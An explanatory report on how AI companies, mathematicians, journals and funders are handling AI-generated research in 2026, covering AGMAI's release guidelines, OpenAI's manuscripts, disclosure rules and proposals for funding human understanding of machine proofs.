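Most measures for keeping people in charge of research are voluntary. Anthropic doesn't have to let METR test whether its staff understand their own research, and OpenAI doesn't have to take anyone's advice on how to publish a proof. Journals, conferences and funders have binding rules because they can reject a paper or refuse a grant, but a company that needs neither publication nor grants can ignore them. Mathematicians have written the most detailed proposals, because in 2026 AI companies began solving mathematical problems faster than mathematicians could read the solutions.

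### Advice on how to release a proof

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. It started work in September 2026 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI formed the group. But AGMAI says OpenAI approached some of the members about an advisory board, and they decided, with the company's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. The members are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company.

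AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside mathematicians can't use, then advises companies that do it anyway. More than 600 people had answered a request for feedback, and the group says a "clear plurality" of them supported the recommendations, which could be fewer than half.

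The advice depends on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands it and takes responsibility for it, she should publish it in the usual way, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. The talks matter because colleagues can question her, which serves as an informal, public comprehension audit.

If nobody understands the result yet, the company has more to do. It should search the literature and cite earlier work that contains the same ideas, even if its model found them independently. It should have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and without invented terminology. It should post the paper in a repository that no AI company controls and that provides a permanent identifier, a record of every change and preferably a place for comments. The company should also publish the model's name, the prompts,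 a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.

AGMAI wants companies to formalise proofs as far as possible. It also suggests adding data that link each part of the written proof to its formal counterpart, which would make it much easier to find mismatches like those in the Navier–Stokes paper. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

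Most of this takes little effort, since a company already has the prompts and knows the name of its model. Formalisation takes more work and time, so AGMAI lets companies publish before formalising if the delay would be too long, provided they state clearly what a computer has checked.

Companies decide for themselves whether a result counts as understood, which is a weakness. A company in a hurry could name a mathematician who has read only the model's summary. Questions after a talk might reveal this, but only after newspapers had reported the announcement.

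The group also cannot enforce anything. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that companies can ignore the advice and will probably use it for publicity. He joined because he felt mathematicians who refused to explain how to publish properly could hardly complain about bad publishing afterwards. Jérôme Buzzi replied under the post that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to help meet them. He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

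### Why the failures matter

A count of failures is useful even when anyone can check the successes, because checking a proof by hand takes weeks and the number of failures affects how many wrong proofs to expect.

Suppose a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the problems it can't solve, and the company publishes everything that looks right. If the model tries 400 problems and solves 360, its 40 failures produce about one wrong proof. If it tries 4,000 problems and solves 360, its 3,640 failures produce about 73 wrong proofs, or about one in six of those published. Readers see several hundred impressive papers in both cases, so they need to know the number of attempts to judge how suspicious to be of any one paper. A Lean proof removes most of this danger for the theorem it covers, so the number of attempts matters most for results without one.

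The failures also add to the computing time behind each published result. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems took three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the average for a published result, the total was about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 published result families.

AGMAI didn't ask for a list of the problems the model had failed to solve. A doctoral student choosing a thesis topic would want that list as well as a count, so that she didn't spend three years on a problem the model could solve in an afternoon.

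### What OpenAI did a week later

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the company said it had followed AGMAI's guidelines, but it did not release the prompts or the computing time for individual problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the summaries of the model's reasoning cover ten result families. The table compares the guidelines with the release.

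| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's release |
|---|---|
| Don't test advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Used an unreleased model and plans to keep testing |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Published within weeks of announcing more than 100 solved problems |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
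| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub and is looking at alternatives |
| Record later changes | Keeps earlier versions public |
| Publish the model's name and the prompts | Published neither |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of 372 families |
| Give the time and cost of each result | Gave an average and overall estimates of computing |
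| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Had done so for about 42% of the main results |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems it tried, about 4,000 |
| Pay for work on human understanding | Promised to fund workshops and conferences |

The number of problems tried is useful, but it isn't the number of failures. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because one family may answer several problems. OpenAI also published only results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more.

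OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. A prompt that states only the problem is very different from one that suggests which technique to try, and without the prompts, readers can't tell which kind OpenAI used. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said such claims should count as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can repeat the results.

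OpenAI mostly followed the advice that didn't require it to give up control or reveal how it got the results, which partly supports Buzzi's doubts. But the company published its number of attempts, which AI companies rarely do, and Hairer could reasonably consider that worth a week's unpaid work.

### Disclosure, limits and penalties

Journals, preprint servers and funders can reject work, which AGMAI can't. Their most common rule is that a person must be the author and take responsibility. Monperrus, in *Designing a Scientific System Ready for AI Generated Papers*, cites arXiv as a major platform that requires human authors. Since 2023, arXiv has asked authors to disclose significant use of text-generating AI, and it holds them responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it.

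This rule takes almost no effort to apply and is in force nearly everywhere. It helps mainly after someone has found a fault, by establishing who is to blame. It can't make authors read their own papers, as the chatbot's apology left in the paper on infant surgery shows.

Disclosure rules have worked badly so far. In a preprint from December 2025, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined the policies of 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had rules on AI, most of which required disclosure. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed any use of AI. Many authors had presumably not used it, but even if only one in ten had, about 99% of those who used it did not disclose it.

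Authors gain nothing by disclosing that they used AI, and doing so may make a reviewer suspicious. They are unlikely to face any consequences if they don't disclose it, and a journal can't safely punish them on the basis of a detector's score. The rules also tend to treat a corrected comma the same as a machine-written analysis, so honest authors may not know what to report.

Penalties need better evidence than a detector can provide. ICML's hidden watermarks provided it, but they seem to have missed most of the reviewers who broke the rules, and they stop working once people learn to look for them.

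Limits on the number of submissions are easier to enforce than rules about AI use, because nobody has to work out who wrote what. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead investigator. It introduced the limit after one investigator submitted more than 40 in a single round. At the same time it stopped considering applications substantially written by AI, and warned that it could end a grant if it discovered this later. The limit will probably have more effect than the ban because it is hard to prove that AI "substantially" wrote an application, but it will also occasionally block a good proposal from a scientist who has already submitted six.

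Conferences have tried similar things. CVPR limited authors to 25 papers each in 2025, which would affect almost no one except the heads of very large laboratories. IJCAI, a general AI conference, charged $100 for most submissions in 2026 but let authors with only one paper submit it free. For machine-written papers with a 5% chance of acceptance, the fee would raise the earlier estimate of $2,800 per accepted paper to $4,800. The added cost might discourage a careless student, but probably not someone whose university pays a larger bonus for a publication.

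arXiv chose a narrower limit. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, because it was receiving too many that AI had helped to write. This saves the moderators' time and gives more work to journals. A good survey of a fast-moving field may now reach readers months late. The rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers, which are what AI research systems mostly produce.

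### A separate place for AI-written papers

In November 2025, Monperrus proposed a preprint server that openly accepts AI authors. Each paper would come with a record of the model, the software around it and any people who guided or checked the work. Software would pick out the papers worth a person's time, and authors would have to supply material that a computer could check, such as working code in computer science, or protein structures and coded protocols in biology.

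A separate server makes sense for results that nobody claims to understand, because readers would know from the start what kind of paper they were reading. It would also spare ordinary reviewers some work. The alphaXiv trial, with its 936 studies, already worked somewhat like this.

Authors would choose whether to use a separate server for AI-written papers, and that is a problem. A laboratory that is open about its AI system would use the server, but someone who needs publications for a promotion would put her own name on the machine's paper and send it to a journal as before. The server could end up with the most honest AI-written papers while journals kept receiving the others. If an AI reviewer does the sorting, it may pass polished fabrications, as AI reviewers have in tests.

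AGMAI's version avoids the first problem because it concerns companies that want people to know AI wrote the proofs. A public comment section would also help. The Indian Express quotes Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, on the danger that wrong results spread as others build on them. If an objection appears next to the paper, mathematicians can see it before they cite the result. Someone would still need to find the time to write the objection.

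### Paying people to explain, and hiring those who do

AGMAI thinks a company that publishes results nobody understands should help pay for the work of understanding them. The amount would depend on how important and complicated the results were. Existing nonprofits with experience awarding grants would distribute the money, and neither the companies nor AGMAI would choose the projects. This separation is sensible because a company would probably prefer to fund accounts of its most famous proofs, and a specialist whom OpenAI paid directly might hesitate to write that one of its proofs contained nothing new.

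Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren took a little over two months to write their readable account of the Navier–Stokes proof. If each of the 372 families in October's release needed two specialists for one month, the work would take 62 person-years and cost roughly $9 million, at $150,000 per person-year. A large AI company could afford that, since The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the Navier–Stokes effort alone used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Finding the specialists would be harder, because very few mathematicians can explain a new result on operator algebras, and they have their own research and students.

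OpenAI's promise to fund workshops and conferences is a start. A week-long workshop can get people talking about a proof, but someone still has to spend months writing afterwards. Much also depends on who chooses the topics.

Funding for explanation won't help much if explaining hurts a young mathematician's career. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that hiring and promotion have depended for decades mainly on proving theorems. The participants want departments to give much less weight to being first to prove a result, particularly when an AI tool can produce the argument with little effort. They would count turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution in itself.

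They also suggest that a paper using a theorem should cite whichever account of it helps the reader most, a change that departments' hiring committees would notice. Under that rule, Lei and Ren could receive the citations that would otherwise go to OpenAI's 166 pages. A mathematician who had proved part of a result before an AI published all of it would also get credit for the expertise she had gained.

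The summit's participants suggest that job applications include statements on communication, explanatory videos and writing for different audiences. Some of these are easy to fake. A chatbot can write a fluent statement about the applicant's love of teaching and a script for her video, and committees would again be judging polish. Asking her to explain a proof at a blackboard for an hour would be a much better test, but it would take an hour of everyone's time, and a department with 400 applicants would need another way to choose whom to invite. The participants admit that their changes may increase faculty workload for a while.

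Participants' top recommendations include funding for students and early-career mathematicians. They also want to keep open some ways of contributing that don't need AI. They say departments might accept research statements without future plans during the transition period, a sign that it has become hard to predict what will still be worth proving in three years.

Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao wants more human-centred training and stronger oral defences. MIT's mathematics department encourages students on its website to use AI in research but not for exercises set by a mentor. Using AI for those exercises, it says, is like training for a marathon on a motorcycle. It also says that handing in a solution one can't explain breaches academic integrity. A teacher can enforce that rule by asking the student to explain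 the solution, and the rule is consistent with experiments in which students learned less when a chatbot gave them full answers. Of all the proposals for protecting understanding, this is the easiest, and a department could adopt it immediately.

The summit's advice is not binding. A department that stopped counting theorems might fear falling behind in rankings to one that still counted them, and a student can't safely spend a year on exposition until she knows that the departments she will apply to have stopped too.

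### Who gets to choose the problems

Mathematicians choose problems partly for what they will learn from working on them. Gowers was about 11 when he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences eventually gives a constant for every power. He never got near a proof of the theorem, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them far better because he had already played with them.

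Gowers tells this story in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), in support of a letter he declined to sign. In that letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Tao posted on his blog on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists argue that companies solve famous problems to measure their models, whereas mathematicians use such problems to gain understanding. They fear that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground". Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25, compared it to being dropped by helicopter on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September.

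*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* describes well what could be lost, but it doesn't propose a rule that anyone could follow or break. In it, 25 Fields medallists ask mathematicians, companies and society to address the problem urgently. Gowers objected that many mathematicians, including him, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a way to do it, and he didn't want to tell them they had the wrong temperament. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, made a more practical criticism in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He wrote that universities have rewarded people for producing papers for decades, so it is strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. He thought the medallists had missed a chance to push for different rewards. The Harvard summit did much of that six weeks later.

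The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is older and more specific. It grew out of a conference in the Netherlands in September 2025, and 16 researchers spent eight months writing it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it had more than 2,600 signatories in June. The working group warns that people may come to study what suits automated tools instead of what experts consider important. With university budgets under pressure, researchers may also find it hard to refuse money offered on a company's terms.

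Its recommendations cover all four functions of oversight. Authors should disclose their tools and take sole responsibility for correctness, and mathematicians should insist on peer-reviewed publication rather than settle for a press release. The most important recommendation for the choice of questions is to fund research laboratories and computing that don't depend on industry, so that a mathematician could use powerful tools on a problem no company cares about. This would be by far the most expensive measure discussed here, and it would need governments to act. A public computing centre could also easily be several years behind the companies by the time it opened. The group suggests cheaper help too, such as legal advice for academics who negotiate with AI companies.

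Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that trying to preserve a culture unchanged through a large technological shift usually fails. He would prefer new kinds of recognition and new standards for tenure and attribution. The objection seems unfair to the parts about public laboratories, which would be new. It applies better to the demand that results keep appearing in traditional journals, since the journals can't keep up.

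The 752 members of the US-based Association for Human Mathematics go further, pledging not to work with commercial AI companies or publish AI-written mathematics, the Indian Express reports. Two days after the October release, the association said that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged others to stop working with OpenAI. It pointed out that AGMAI's first request had been to stop such testing altogether, and that OpenAI had ignored that request while citing AGMAI's advice.

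That criticism is accurate. But the boycott is unlikely to stop the companies, because they need few mathematicians when a model can answer a problem from a single prompt. It could deny them the approval of respected experts, which they also want. The boycott mostly harms its own members, who compete for jobs with people who use the tools. And if the members all refuse to talk to the companies, the people who do talk to them will be those least inclined to object.

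### The case for carrying on

The companies have reasons other than publicity to keep testing their models on open problems. OpenAI says that AI could eventually give researchers new tools for making discoveries, and that it expanded these tests because its models had begun to score near the maximum on existing mathematics benchmarks. Open problems make good tests because no one can have leaked the answers. This explanation is reasonable, but it also confirms the medallists' complaint that companies use the problems to measure their models.

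Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, makes the broader argument in the other response to the letter. Mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood, so building on machine-checked ones only adds to their tools. Finding a ship's longitude was once a famous problem with large prizes, and nobody regrets that satellites now do it. He thinks it is itself a discovery if a famous problem turns out to be easy for a machine.

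The comparison with longitude works for results that people want to use, since a sailor can find his position without knowing how the clock works. It works less well for a problem like Navier–Stokes, whose value lay mostly in the ideas. *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, an Economist article that appeared in Hindustan Times, argues that humanity can hardly be worse off for having more knowledge. That is true of each proof on its own, but the medallists worry about whether there will still be people who can understand later ones.

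Holding results back would also hurt people. Tao told Bumiller that the rush is hurting young mathematicians, who may lose years of work when a machine solves their problem. But if OpenAI had kept its proofs secret until somebody understood them, a student working on one of those problems would have lost even more time. AGMAI's approach handles this well by asking companies to release significant results promptly, label them as not yet understood, and pay for the work of understanding them afterwards.

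The reasons for publishing answers quickly don't justify choosing those problems. Companies could invite mathematicians to nominate questions they need answered, and agree to leave others alone for a few years. But a reserved list would bind only the companies that accepted it, and once a strong model is on sale, anyone with a subscription can try the reserved problems. AGMAI's request concerns unreleased models because the group worries about a two-tier system, in which a few companies race ahead with tools that the rest of the field can't use.

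### What would work in medicine and biology

All of AGMAI's advice except formalisation also applies to experiments. Reporting how many attempts failed carries over best, and it matters even more in experiments because no computer can certify that the published successes are real. Someone who reads that a blood measurement is linked to a disease needs to know how many other pairs of measurements and diseases the AI tested.

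Medicine has tried a version of this for two decades. Since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling patients, so that failed trials leave a record. American law later required the results of many trials to appear on a public website within a year of completion. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that only 41% of 4,209 trials had met the deadline, and 64% had reported results at all. The regulator could have fined sponsors that didn't report, but it had not fined any. An AI company under a voluntary rule would probably do worse. But its software can record every attempt automatically, which a hospital can't do, so an honest company would find it easier to comply.

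Prompts and logs are as useful in biology as in mathematics, but patients' records have to stay private, and nobody should publish the full working notes of an AI that has found a way to make a virus more dangerous. An independent examiner could inspect such material in confidence, as embedded evaluators do inside AI companies.

Checking experimental results would require paying for replication rather than exposition. A biologist can't confirm by reading alone that an enzyme does what an AI company claims. Somebody has to repeat the experiment, preferably in a laboratory with no connection to the company. Replication is slow even for human work. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 well-known papers, but completed 50, from 23 papers, in about eight years. None of the 193 was described in enough detail in the published paper for the team to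 design a repeat without asking the original researchers. This is a strong argument for requiring full protocols from AI-run laboratories, which must write down each step for a robot anyway.

The label "not yet understood" would also mean something different in medicine, because patients would die if a rule made them wait for an explanation of a drug that works. Heidari and Mohseni's distinction between "verified" and "understood" suits this case, provided that "verified" means the drug has passed a proper trial, not that it got a good score from an AI reviewer.

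The European Commission first published its living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research in March 2024, and plans to keep updating them. They apply to every field. Under the guidelines, researchers are responsible for whatever they produce with AI and should state which tools they used substantially and how. They should not put other people's unpublished work into a tool that might keep it, and should avoid substantial use of AI in peer review or in judging grant proposals. Universities should train their staff, monitor how staff use AI and, where possible, run AI tools on the university's own computers. Funders should be open about their own use of AI and ask applicants to declare theirs.

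This advice is sensible, and much of it would cost little beyond training and computers. But it is optional, and voluntary disclosure has a poor record. The Commission also wrote it mainly for scientists using chatbots, so it fits less well when a company's agents carry out the whole study and the people responsible work outside any university. The EU's binding AI law doesn't fill that gap, because it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research.
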